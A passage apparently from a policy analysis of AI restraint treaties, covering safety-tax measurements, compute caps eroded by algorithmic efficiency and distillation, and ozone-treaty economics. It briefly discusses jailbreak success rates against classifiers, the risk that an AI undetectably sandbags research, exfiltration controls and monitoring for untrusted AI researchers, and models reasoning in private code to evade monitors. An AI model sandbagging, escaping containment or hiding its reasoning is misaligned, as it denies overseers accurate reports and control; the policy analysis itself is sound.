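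The upper limit of 90 per cent implies that people would still do much of the work. If AI did its part of a project instantly and a person did the rest at the usual pace, output would rise by 90 per cent only if the person's part had been 53 per cent of the original work (1 ÷ 1.9). If the person's part were 10 per cent, output would be ten times as high. In RAND's equation, technological progress is proportional to research effort, so a tool that multiplied output by ten in every field would at first produce roughly five times as much progress as one that raised it by 90 per cent.

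Some results from 2026 are far outside the range. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days with limited human guidance, although people had expected it to take years. If the expected time was three years, Claude was about 100 times faster. The same month, OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a proposed solution to a major mathematical problem, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026).

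Both cases overstate what a typical researcher gains. The first was a translation of a known proof, the second built on earlier human research, and mathematicians do not have to wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. Early tools could even slow people down. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR had 16 programmers do 246 tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. This is weak evidence about current tools, which are much stronger, but it shows how much the effect depends on the task and the date.

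A more basic problem is that the largest gains came with very little human involvement. RAND's range might be about right for systems that need a researcher at every step, but a system that works for 11 days with limited guidance may belong in Agent World. If so, the fast results are evidence of how much a ban on agents would sacrifice, but only weak evidence about the value of tools.

### Whether the Riemann proof was the work of a tool

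The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is a good test of that distinction. The hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude.

Alpöge chose the problem. According to the statement quoted in *Re* (Borretti, 2026), he had secretly planned since his student days to work on it one day and had tried to learn every technique that might be useful. He also chose the approach, combining two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. He guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem, and from there "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He wrote that one of Claude's suggestions, about how many times to repeat a key step, was enough to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". *Claude and Levent Alpöge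 Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the timeline in the statement runs from 6 October to 16 November, about six weeks.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone and that Alpöge drove a collaboration lasting months. An earlier attempt partly supports him. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis when asked to try, but had made progress on a related problem that Scientific American called significant. Claude also showed some initiative in that work by offering to write up a finding nobody had asked for and recommending that a human number theorist check it.

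Under the definition used so far, in which a tool assists a person who directs the work, Claude was a tool at the start of the project and much closer to an agent by the end. The division of labour shifted as the work went beyond what Alpöge could do himself, with no change of product and no need for new software. A treaty that allowed tools and banned agents would have needed a rule for deciding when in those six weeks the project became illegal.

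A rule about actions would treat the case differently. If a treaty allowed any amount of thinking inside a sealed computer and banned only actions outside it, the proof would have been legal, because Claude did not have to spend money, contact strangers or operate machinery to produce it. Mathematics suits such a rule unusually well because a computer can also check the result. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people had ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, although no person could have read it all in that time. Medicine and military planning have no equivalent of Lean, so a person asked to approve such a long argument in those fields could only trust it.

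Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, finds the proof hopeful because superhuman research arrived before AI had broad autonomy in the real world. Researchers might use such systems to solve alignment before more dangerous ones appear. But Snider also thinks Claude was reliable enough to leave unsupervised on a computer for weeks, and a reader asked how research differs from real-world autonomy. It is also hard to tell when a system is holding back if you cannot judge its best work. Snider admits that if Claude had wrongly called the problem too hard, Alpöge would probably not have noticed.

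Sealing the computer would protect against accidents in the outside world, but it would not help much if the main danger is an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the methods behind the proof should work on anything developers can test definitively, including the design of better AI systems.

### The safety tax

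The safety tax is the performance, money or time that a developer loses by building or running a system more safely. If unrestricted AI is worth V to a state and the tax is a share t of that value, the state's cost of restraint when it adopts the safe version is tV plus the cost of switching. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover several kinds of safety tax, but only for safeguards on ordinary models, not for the four designs.

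*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes separate models that Anthropic's researchers trained to screen both users' questions to Claude and its answers, mainly to stop it from helping to make chemical or biological weapons. In a test with 10,000 artificial attempts to get round Claude's safeguards, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. Running them took 23.7 per cent more compute, and Claude needlessly refused an extra 0.38 per cent of real users' requests.

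The overhead then fell quickly. In January 2026 Anthropic described a new version, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which screens every exchange with a check that uses very little compute and passes only suspicious ones to a check that uses more. This system added about 1 per cent to compute and refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic.

Safety training can reduce accuracy much more. In *Safety Tax* (2025), Huang, Hu and colleagues trained a reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, using two different sets of examples. The set that included careful reasoning about safety reduced average accuracy on reasoning tests by about 7 per cent, but left the model answering many harmful requests. The set that taught the model to refuse almost immediately nearly eliminated harmful answers, but reduced accuracy by about 31 per cent. The method was simple and the model fairly small, so a large developer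 could probably do better, but the result shows that a safeguard can damage abilities unrelated to the hazard.

Delays are harder to measure because companies rarely publish their original schedules. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed more time for safety tests on a model with publicly downloadable weights, which it had planned to release the following week. The model came out on 5 August, about three weeks late. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview, described earlier, was a larger sacrifice of the same kind, since most customers could not buy the model at all.

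Safety measures can also earn back their cost. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained to follow instructions to those of a model more than 100 times its size without that training. Customers value reliability, so developers will adopt many safeguards without a treaty.

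### Why a small tax now may not stay small

These low figures come from safeguards that block a few rare and unwanted uses. Hardly any customers want help with nerve agents, so Anthropic loses almost nothing by refusing. A safeguard against the hazard of a system planning and acting for weeks without supervision has to restrict an ability that many customers are paying for.

Human review is one safeguard that slows work proportionally more as models become more capable. Suppose a model takes nine hours to do a task and a person needs one hour to check the result. The check adds 11 per cent to the time. If a later model does the same task 100 times faster, in 5.4 minutes, the one-hour check adds more than 1,100 per cent, and anyone who drops it can work about 12 times faster. The later model's work may also be harder to check.

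Stronger models need more reliable safeguards. A 4.4 per cent success rate for attackers may be tolerable when a successful attack yields partial help with a weapon, but it would be far too high if one success could release a system that nobody could shut down. Pushing the rate towards zero usually means refusing more harmless requests, checking more work or giving up some uses entirely. Companies also tend to adopt the cheapest safeguards first, so published figures on safeguards in use leave out those they could not afford. The figures also omit safeguards that looked impossible for one company, such as the highest level of security, which was part of the reason Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone.

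Even if the tax stayed at the same percentage, the cost of restraint would rise as AI became more valuable. In the two-state example, with no switching cost, a 20 per cent tax on AI worth 10 units gives a cost of restraint of 2. This is less than the benefit to each state (b = 3), so each would accept the tax alone if it lost nothing to its rival. If AI were worth 40 units, the cost of restraint would be 8, and even a joint agreement would leave both states worse off unless the danger it removed had also grown.

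The tax may not be large. The compute needed to run Anthropic's classifiers fell by more than 90% in about a year, and stronger models may check one another's work or help people design more efficient safeguards. If the Scientist AI became more trustworthy with more compute, its tax might fall as it improved. But measurements on today's models cannot show whether the tax will fall or rise sharply.

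### Cheap restraint or the loss of the main benefit

Safe AI designs might keep the cost of restraint low because many of the largest promised benefits of advanced AI, such as new medicines and better materials, begin with knowledge. A system that explains a disease and proposes experiments could provide much of that knowledge while people decide what to do with it. If unrestricted AI is worth 10 and a safe design is worth 9, the cost of restraint is 1, and a state would adopt the safe design even if its rival did not, as long as this lost it less than 2 to the rival. AlphaFold and the Riemann proof show that AI can produce valuable science without acting in the outside world.

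However, the autonomy that makes AI hazardous may also make it valuable. To replace a worker, an AI system has to plan, act and cope with surprises alone, and those abilities make it hard to control. Most of the growth in RAND's Agent World comes from replacing workers in this way. If autonomy accounts for 7 of the 10 units, a ban on it deprives each state of 7, more than the 6 that joint restraint brings. Armed forces would be most reluctant to give up cyber agents and autonomous weapons, because a tool that waits for a person's approval may lose to an agent that does not.

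Safe AI designs look like good substitutes for unrestricted frontier AI in science and professional advice, where people can wait for an answer and often test it. They look like poor substitutes in labour-saving automation and combat, where the main attraction of AI is that it replaces a person. The ozone treaty's members faced a similar mix and exempted the uses that had no good replacement, but in AI those uses are among the largest and most dangerous.

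## Existing and compute-efficient AI as a substitute for larger training runs

States that gave up larger training runs would keep the models they already have, and AI could still become more useful under a compute cap. People could put existing models to wider use, developers could improve their training methods or train small models on the output of large ones, and users could spend more compute on each answer. But some of these improvements would also let a developer build a dangerous model without breaking the cap.

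### Getting more from the same compute

According to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more compute than MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that leaving existing models in use lowers the economic cost of a halt and makes it politically easier. AI could also be used much more widely, since the Anthropic Institute estimated that in mid-2026 people used it for only about a tenth of the work it could affect.

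The later a halt begins, the more useful and more dangerous the existing models will be. A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If existing models could already cause a catastrophe, or do much of the research needed to build one that could, states would have to monitor even small groups of chips. Barnett adds that if states did not trust the monitoring, they might have to switch the chips off, and so lose existing models as a substitute for larger training runs.

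Better training methods and data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed, a run of 10^24 operations has an effective compute of 2 × 10^24 operations.

In distillation, developers train a small model on the output of a large one. The table, from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), compares DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its answers. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

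| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model keeps most of its teacher's score on MATH but well under half on AIME. Epoch AI thinks distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but doubts that a model a hundred times smaller could match its teacher on every kind of task.

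A cap would do little to limit the distillation of existing models. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into a smaller model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a 32-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 8 × 10^20 operations. This is less than a tenth of the level at which supervision of training would start under the MIRI draft, and 16 H100 chips could do it in about 13 hours. These figures exclude the smaller model's original training and the computation needed to produce the text.

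Users can also give a model more compute when it answers, so that it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. If a model solves a problem one time in five, and someone can recognise a correct solution, ten independent attempts raise the chance of success to 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰), using ten times the compute. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 for capability, while o3, which reasons before it answers, scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The MIRI draft would allow such further training of an existing model only up to 10^23 operations.

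### How fast a given ability becomes cheaper

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. One method is to find models that match an earlier model's ability with less training compute than any previous model needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its statistical results. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so these comparisons can depend on a handful of models.

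The threefold yearly fall in the compute needed that Scher and colleagues use is one of the lower estimates. In February 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure was between 2 and 50, and it described the evidence as "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest of these estimates, which would halve the compute needed every two months.

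The 60-fold figure measures how fast developers match an existing ability. Matching is easier than extending the frontier because developers can copy methods and distil stronger models. The figure may still be the more relevant rate for a cap set below today's frontier, since developers working under the cap would start by catching up with existing models.

The price users pay for AI has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At those rates, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $10 to $40 in two years. Cheaper chips and competition explain part of the fall. Better algorithms account for the rest, about a threefold gain each year, according to a passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

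New abilities also spread quickly to models that anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists measurements showing that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones on average in May 2026, and six to seven months behind in hacking ability in October. It also lists an August 2025 measurement showing that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching the frontier within a year.

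### A fixed cap while methods improve

Suppose governments set a cap of 10^24 operations, leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and never change either limit. If methods improve threefold a year, the cap permits nine times as much effective compute after two years. The last two columns show how far governments would have to lower the limits to keep the strongest permitted models at their original ability.

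| Years | Effective compute under the fixed cap | Cap needed to hold ability constant | Unmonitored chips needed to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

Users would benefit, because developers could legally train better models every year. But the cap would restrain developers less each year, and after two years the effect would be the same as if governments had raised it ninefold. Secret training would also become easier. Sixteen H100s need about two years to train a model with 10^24 operations, but after two years of better methods they could train an equally capable model in about 81 days.

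Finke therefore argues that a cap will not pause AI development, even if governments set it below the compute that developers commonly use, because data and algorithms will keep improving. A cap would still slow development. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If methods also improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without a cap and threefold with one. Progress that takes two years without a cap would then take nearly five years with one. If methods improved tenfold a year, two years of uncapped progress would take about three and a half years under a cap.

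A cap's protection depends heavily on how quickly training methods become more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^27 operations to train with today's methods. It would fit under a cap of 10^24 after ten years if efficiency improved twofold a year, about six years at threefold, three years at tenfold, and 20 months at 60-fold.

A cap might also slow the improvement in methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes that help more in larger training runs. One was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In its experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If training runs stopped growing, this advantage would stop growing too. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance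 capabilities* adds that researchers have historically needed a lot of compute to develop and test the largest advances.

However, the 88 per cent figure depends on extrapolating to runs about 100,000 times larger than any in the experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found substantial gains without large runs, training models with up to 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap. At that scale, improvements between 2019 and 2025 made data 12 times as efficient and model designs 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. A cap would probably slow the improvement in methods but, given these results, is unlikely to stop it.

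### Why cheap training differs from cheap solar power

Cheap solar power reduces the gain from burning coal because a utility can supply the same electricity without the carbon dioxide. Compute-efficient training improves the models allowed under a cap, but it also makes prohibited models cheaper to train. A model that needs less compute but is equally dangerous fails the hazard test, like the cheaper CFC in the earlier example.

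Hacking is a current example. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. People who want to misuse such a model can download it without training anything.

As training requires less compute, inspectors also have less to detect. A secret AI project would need fewer chips each year, whereas a country secretly burning coal would need as much coal as before. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must either monitor more compute over time or monitor a large amount from the start. This would add to the rising cost of inspection in Gan's model, in which the number of chips grows but methods don't improve. Barnett thinks controls on compute would probably become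 infeasible if one consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Restrictions on research

The MIRI draft would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training one model across scattered chips, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. An international technical body would prohibit some of this research and supervise the rest. Any training run above 10^22 operations could use only methods on an approved list, which would make it harder for a developer to profit from a secret discovery. In an emergency, the body's director could lower the cap immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need American and Chinese approval to continue.

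Sudden advances are harder to control than gradual ones. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery could undermine the cap with little warning. They also say that the agreement would not be robust to a different approach to AI that succeeded with far less compute. In the version published in July 2026, they still warn that advances in development methods "could hurt" the agreement's efficacy.

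Restricting research raises the cost of restraint further. The draft's ban covers research on better algorithms for running models, so the price of existing abilities would fall more slowly. It would also stop AI chips from improving. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023. At that rate, the same money would buy about 54 times as much after ten years. A state that joined the agreement would lose much of this saving as well as the stronger models. It could still use existing models more widely, distil them with known methods and use more compute to produce answers, but each would cost more than with better chips.

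Scher and colleagues reply that the restriction can be narrow. Research on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks would remain legal. The technical body could permit training runs above the cap for uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development, so the rules would directly affect few careers. Barnett also favours narrow rules, but thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

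This reply is persuasive about applications but weaker about general methods. Scher and colleagues accept that the restriction may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". If most efficiency gains come from data, as Patel and Han found, inspectors would have to control how companies select and generate training data. A company might do much the same work to prepare data for a medical model as for a general one.

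Tracking a few thousand people would also not be enough if AI systems could do the research themselves. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not clearly able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. By December 2026, according to Lorica, OpenAI's chief scientist thought AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. A narrow restriction on human researchers is likely to achieve less the longer governments wait.

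### Limits on ability instead of compute

Developers could instead agree to limit what their models can do, regardless of how much compute the models use. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A better training method would bring a developer closer to the limit even without extra compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who for this reason considers loss a much better guide than compute.

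OpenAI's figures also show that progress can accelerate suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. gw (2026) suggests a less alarming explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then combined larger runs with two years of accumulated research. Even if this is right, a compute cap would have blocked only the larger runs, not the use of that research.

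Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes OpenAI's data but finds drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could make its models much more capable without exceeding the limit, as the comparison of GPT-4o and o3 suggests. Lorica summarises another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. A limit on loss would also not constrain a secret project that reported no results, so governments would still need to track chips.

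### When efficiency helps an agreement

The two-state example shows why the same improvement can help or harm cooperation. Suppose a banned model is worth 10 to each state and the best permitted model is worth 5, so the cost of restraint, c, is 5. Each state's restraint brings both states a benefit, b, of 3. Better methods then raise the value of the permitted model to 9 and make the banned model cheaper to train, which raises its net value to 11, so c falls to 2.

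| | c | b | Gain from restraining alone | Gain to each from joint restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 5 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| Permitted models remain safe | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Permitted models become dangerous | 2 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| States lower the cap to restore safety | 6 | 3 | −3 | 0 |

If the hazard appears only in very large training runs, greater efficiency makes the permitted models better substitutes, and the cost of restraint falls so far that each state would hold back without an agreement. If the hazard depends on a model's ability, permitted models can become dangerous too. In the third row, obeying the cap prevents only a quarter of the harm it used to prevent, and the agreement is no longer worth its cost. The states could lower the cap until the best permitted model was again worth 5, but the banned model would now be worth 11, and the gain from cooperating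 would disappear.

For hacking, the evidence already favours the less hopeful case, since open models reach the frontier's earlier level within months. For loss of control over AI, nobody knows which abilities would be enough to cause it or how little compute could produce them. A government that relied on efficient models as a substitute would therefore have to keep testing their safety and be ready to lower the cap if they became unsafe.

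## Whether an agreement can bring its own substitutes into being

The ozone treaty's members acted in 1987, before replacements were finished, because the treaty itself gave companies a reason to develop them. If an AI agreement could have the same effect, the lack of a good substitute for frontier AI today would matter less. Governments could start with modest limits and tighten them as safer designs improved.

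### How a modest target can lead to a strict one

In Barrett's 1994 model of environmental treaties, the cost of cutting pollution never changes. Dugoua suggests letting it fall as countries make cuts. Even a modest binding target forces companies to experiment with replacements. Their research makes the next cut cheaper, so governments can then agree to a target they would have refused earlier. She explains this in words without solving the revised model, but a small example shows how it could work.

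Suppose two identical states each have an easy, a medium and a hard use to give up. When a state gives up one use for a round, both states gain 1, so each gains 2 if both give it up. While the treaty is in force, research lowers the cost of giving up each use by 40 per cent every round.

| | Cost of easy use | Cost of medium use | Cost of hard use | Uses given up | Gain to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
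| Round 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 | Easy | 0.50 |
| Round 2 | 0.90 | 1.50 | 2.40 | Easy and medium | 1.60 |
| Round 3 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.44 | All three | 3.12 |

The states include a use in the treaty if giving it up costs less than 2. In round one, a complete ban would cost each state 8 and gain it 6, so both would refuse. By round three, the same ban costs 2.88. Without a treaty, neither state would give up even the easy use, because giving it up costs more than the 1 a state gains by acting alone. Companies would then have no reason to do the research, and a complete ban would still cost 8.

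How far the treaty expands depends on how quickly research lowers costs. The hard use becomes acceptable by round three only if costs fall by about 30 per cent a round. If they fall by 10 per cent, even the medium use still costs slightly more than 2, and the treaty covers no more than it did at the start. The example also assumes that research on easy uses helps with hard ones. That was often true of CFCs, but better refrigerants did not help strawberry growers who relied on methyl bromide.

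### What the treaty models predict

Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that governments would generally do no better by negotiating about technology than about emissions. Countries might share the cost of the research, but each would still prefer to let others pay to adopt the result. He found an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become more worthwhile as more countries use them. Suppose a technology costs a country 5 and brings it 3, plus 0.5 for each other country that has it. Once five countries have adopted the technology, it would bring a sixth 5.5, so that country would gain by adopting it even without a treaty.

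Hoel and de Zeeuw (2009), in *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?*, are more hopeful. In their model, more research makes a clean technology cheaper to adopt, and every country can use the research. In their example, each adoption brings a benefit of 1 to each of the 20 countries, and adopting costs a country 225 divided by total research spending. Without a treaty, the countries could spend 225 between them, which lowers the adoption cost to 1 and leaves each with a net benefit of 7.75. A group of 16 can do better by spending 60 and adopting at a cost of 3.75 each. Its members then get 8.5 each, and the four outsiders get 16 each.

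The group is stable because a member that left would be worse off. The other 15 would get only 7.25 each by carrying on, so they would go back to acting separately, and the country that left would get 7.75 instead of 8.5. This holds only if countries, even without a treaty, would pay for enough research to make everyone want the technology. If they would not, the stable group has 10 members, each gaining just 0.51. The model also assumes that countries are identical and that research always succeeds.

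Cheaper substitutes do not necessarily attract more members. Barrett (2010), in *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies*, considers machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. In one simulation with 100 countries, removal is so expensive that it is worthwhile only if 80 countries do it together, and 80 join. When the cost falls by three-quarters, 20 countries are enough and only 20 join. If countries use only this technology, the treaty secures 80 per cent of the possible gain in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, although the gain achieved is about the same in both.

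*Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Harstad, Lancia and Russo, 2019) examines how technology affects the temptation to cheat. In its model, countries repeatedly invest in technology and then choose their emissions, and they can see what the others did. If governments are too impatient to keep an ideal agreement, the best agreement they can keep requires them to invest more in green technology than would otherwise be efficient. The countries most reluctant to cooperate must invest the most, because they are the most tempted to cheat.

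The two-state example shows why overspending can help. Suppose b is 3, c is 5, p is zero, and governments value a gain in the next round at half of the same gain today. Cooperation fails because it needs a discount factor of at least 2/3, and theirs is 1/2. Now suppose each state can spend 1.7 a round on technology that lowers c to 3.5, a saving of only 1.5. Once a state has invested, it gets 2.5 by showing restraint this round and expects future rounds to be worth another 0.8 in today's terms. The total of 3.3 is more than the 3 it would get by cheating, so the agreement holds.

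Under the same model, there should be less investment in "brown" technology, because it makes polluting more rewarding. The nearest equivalent in AI is probably a growing stock of chips, since a state with more chips gains more by breaking an agreement. Plan A nevertheless adds chips quickly. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, the plan's defenders say they prefer progress through more computing power to progress through better algorithms, because governments can destroy data centres but cannot make researchers forget a method.

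Very cheap green technology can make a treaty harder to enforce. If a substitute is so good that a state would use it anyway, the state cannot convincingly threaten to go back to polluting when another country cheats. Russo, Harstad and Lancia find in *Policies and Instruments for Self-Enforcing Treaties* that impatient countries may then have to limit or tax investment in green technology to keep their threats credible.

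### Whether AI meets the conditions

An agreement can lead to substitutes for what it restricts only if companies believe the rule will last, research can produce a replacement, and someone profits from supplying it.

Companies believed the ozone rules partly because trade restrictions backed them. An AI agreement would start with less credibility. Astral Codex Ten points out that the START and New START nuclear treaties held for a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to a suspension in 2023, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A developer that expected an AI agreement to fail as quickly as the Iran deal would do better to prepare for the race that followed. One reader of Plan A predicted that companies and academics would do this by saving up unpublished work during a pause and releasing it all when it ended.

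Whether a replacement can be developed depends on what it has to do. By 1987 chemists had known about the promising molecules for decades, but they still needed to learn how to make and use them. Equipment for checking an AI agreement seems similarly close, since Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology in Plan A could be ready in one to two years. Nobody has a comparable list of candidates for a safe superintelligence. Another reader suggested that people might be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. That may be too gloomy, but nobody can show that it is wrong, and a binding rule can't produce a discovery that people are not yet able to make.

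### Who would profit from restraint

Profit was the main motive for developing substitutes for CFCs. Dugoua finds that private companies took out about 96 per cent of the patents on these substitutes after 1987, and she knows of no government programme that specifically paid for the research.

Makers of verification hardware would be in much the same position as DuPont, because almost nobody will buy their product until governments require it. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for equipment that would let existing data centres run models but not train them, and for ways to audit AI work without exposing private data. Under an agreement, every large data centre in the United States and China might need both. This equipment may also have the increasing returns Barrett was looking for, because a common inspection standard is more useful to a government when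 its rivals use it too.

Developers that specialise in safety could gain from a rule requiring strong evidence of safety before a model could be sold. They would already have the staff and methods, and their competitors would have to bear the safety tax too. How much they gained would depend on whether they could stop competitors from freely using their inventions. A patent makes an invention public but gives its owner the exclusive right to sell it for a time. Plan A makes companies publish their training methods, which would discourage investment in better algorithms, and presents this as a benefit. Unless the plan also gave inventors some exclusive right or reward, publication would discourage private investment in safer methods too, and governments would have to pay for much of the work.

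Companies that already own powerful models would gain most from a halt like the one MIRI proposes. No newcomer could legally train a stronger model, so existing models would keep their value for longer, although freely downloadable models would limit what these companies could charge. Because they would profit from the halt itself, they would have little reason to develop a safer substitute and some reason to lobby against one that competed with their own models.

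The leading AI developers would lose most under Plan A. Planned Obsolescence, in an essay by a METR staff member, says that total research transparency would mean "essentially wiping out their ludicrously valuable IP" and giving up much of the American lead over China. Companies that are behind would gain what the leaders lost. In the 1980s the biggest CFC producer could expect to lead the market for replacements too, and it came to support the treaty. The biggest AI developers could expect a similar lead under some rules, such as a safety standard they already met, but not if they had to publish their research.

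### Plan A's research programme

Plan A uses the pause mainly to invent a substitute. Once AI systems match the best human experts, up to billions of copies would work on alignment. In the best case, according to Astral Codex Ten, researchers would replace today's models with more mathematical systems whose safety they could prove. The work would be shared under rules that, as Planned Obsolescence describes them, would let anyone see almost everything a company's researchers can see and run any experiment they can run.

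Critics doubt that AI systems nobody fully trusts can do this research honestly. The plan would confine them to guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, while systems from other companies and countries monitored their work. One defender accepts that if these controls failed for expert-level systems, governments would have to pause at a lower level of capability. Those systems would help less with the research, so the substitute would take longer to arrive.

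Aligning a superintelligence involves deciding what it should value, which takes skill at philosophy. A commenter objected that the scenario seems to assume this skill comes automatically with intelligence. One of the plan's writers agreed that this was a big concern and wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The writers hope that years of work with expert-level AI systems would solve the problem, but they have not shown how.

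### When safety research also makes AI stronger

Perhaps more important than any of this, a better understanding of AI can make both the safe and the dangerous versions more capable, whereas a better way to make a replacement refrigerant did not make CFCs more useful. Training models to follow instructions, for example, made them easier to control and also much more valuable. Plan A acknowledges that it is "probably impossible to solve alignment without making some algo progress".

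Suppose that in the three-round example, research still cuts the cost of giving up each use by 40 per cent a round, but also makes the hazardous version more valuable, which adds 1 back to each cost.

| | Cost of easy use | Cost of medium use | Cost of hard use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 4.00 |
| Round 2 | 1.90 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Round 3 | 2.14 | 2.50 | 3.04 |

By round three every cost is above 2, and the states would abandon even the target they started with. If governments could steer research so that it added only 0.5 a round, all three uses would be acceptable by round four. Steering does not have to be perfect, because costs here eventually settle below 2 as long as research adds less than 0.8 a round. The danger is constant in this example, though. If stronger AI is also more dangerous, restraint is worth more, and the agreement could survive a larger side effect.

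Total research transparency is meant to make steering possible by letting regulators see a risky technique early and ban it. Planned Obsolescence gives the example of models that reason in a private code instead of English, which would make them harder to monitor. In a recent METR review, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all said they did not use such designs. But METR could ask only questions with an obvious link to the risk of misalignment, and could not ask a company to describe its training in detail. Inspectors with this limited access might enforce a ban on a known technique, but would probably miss a new one.

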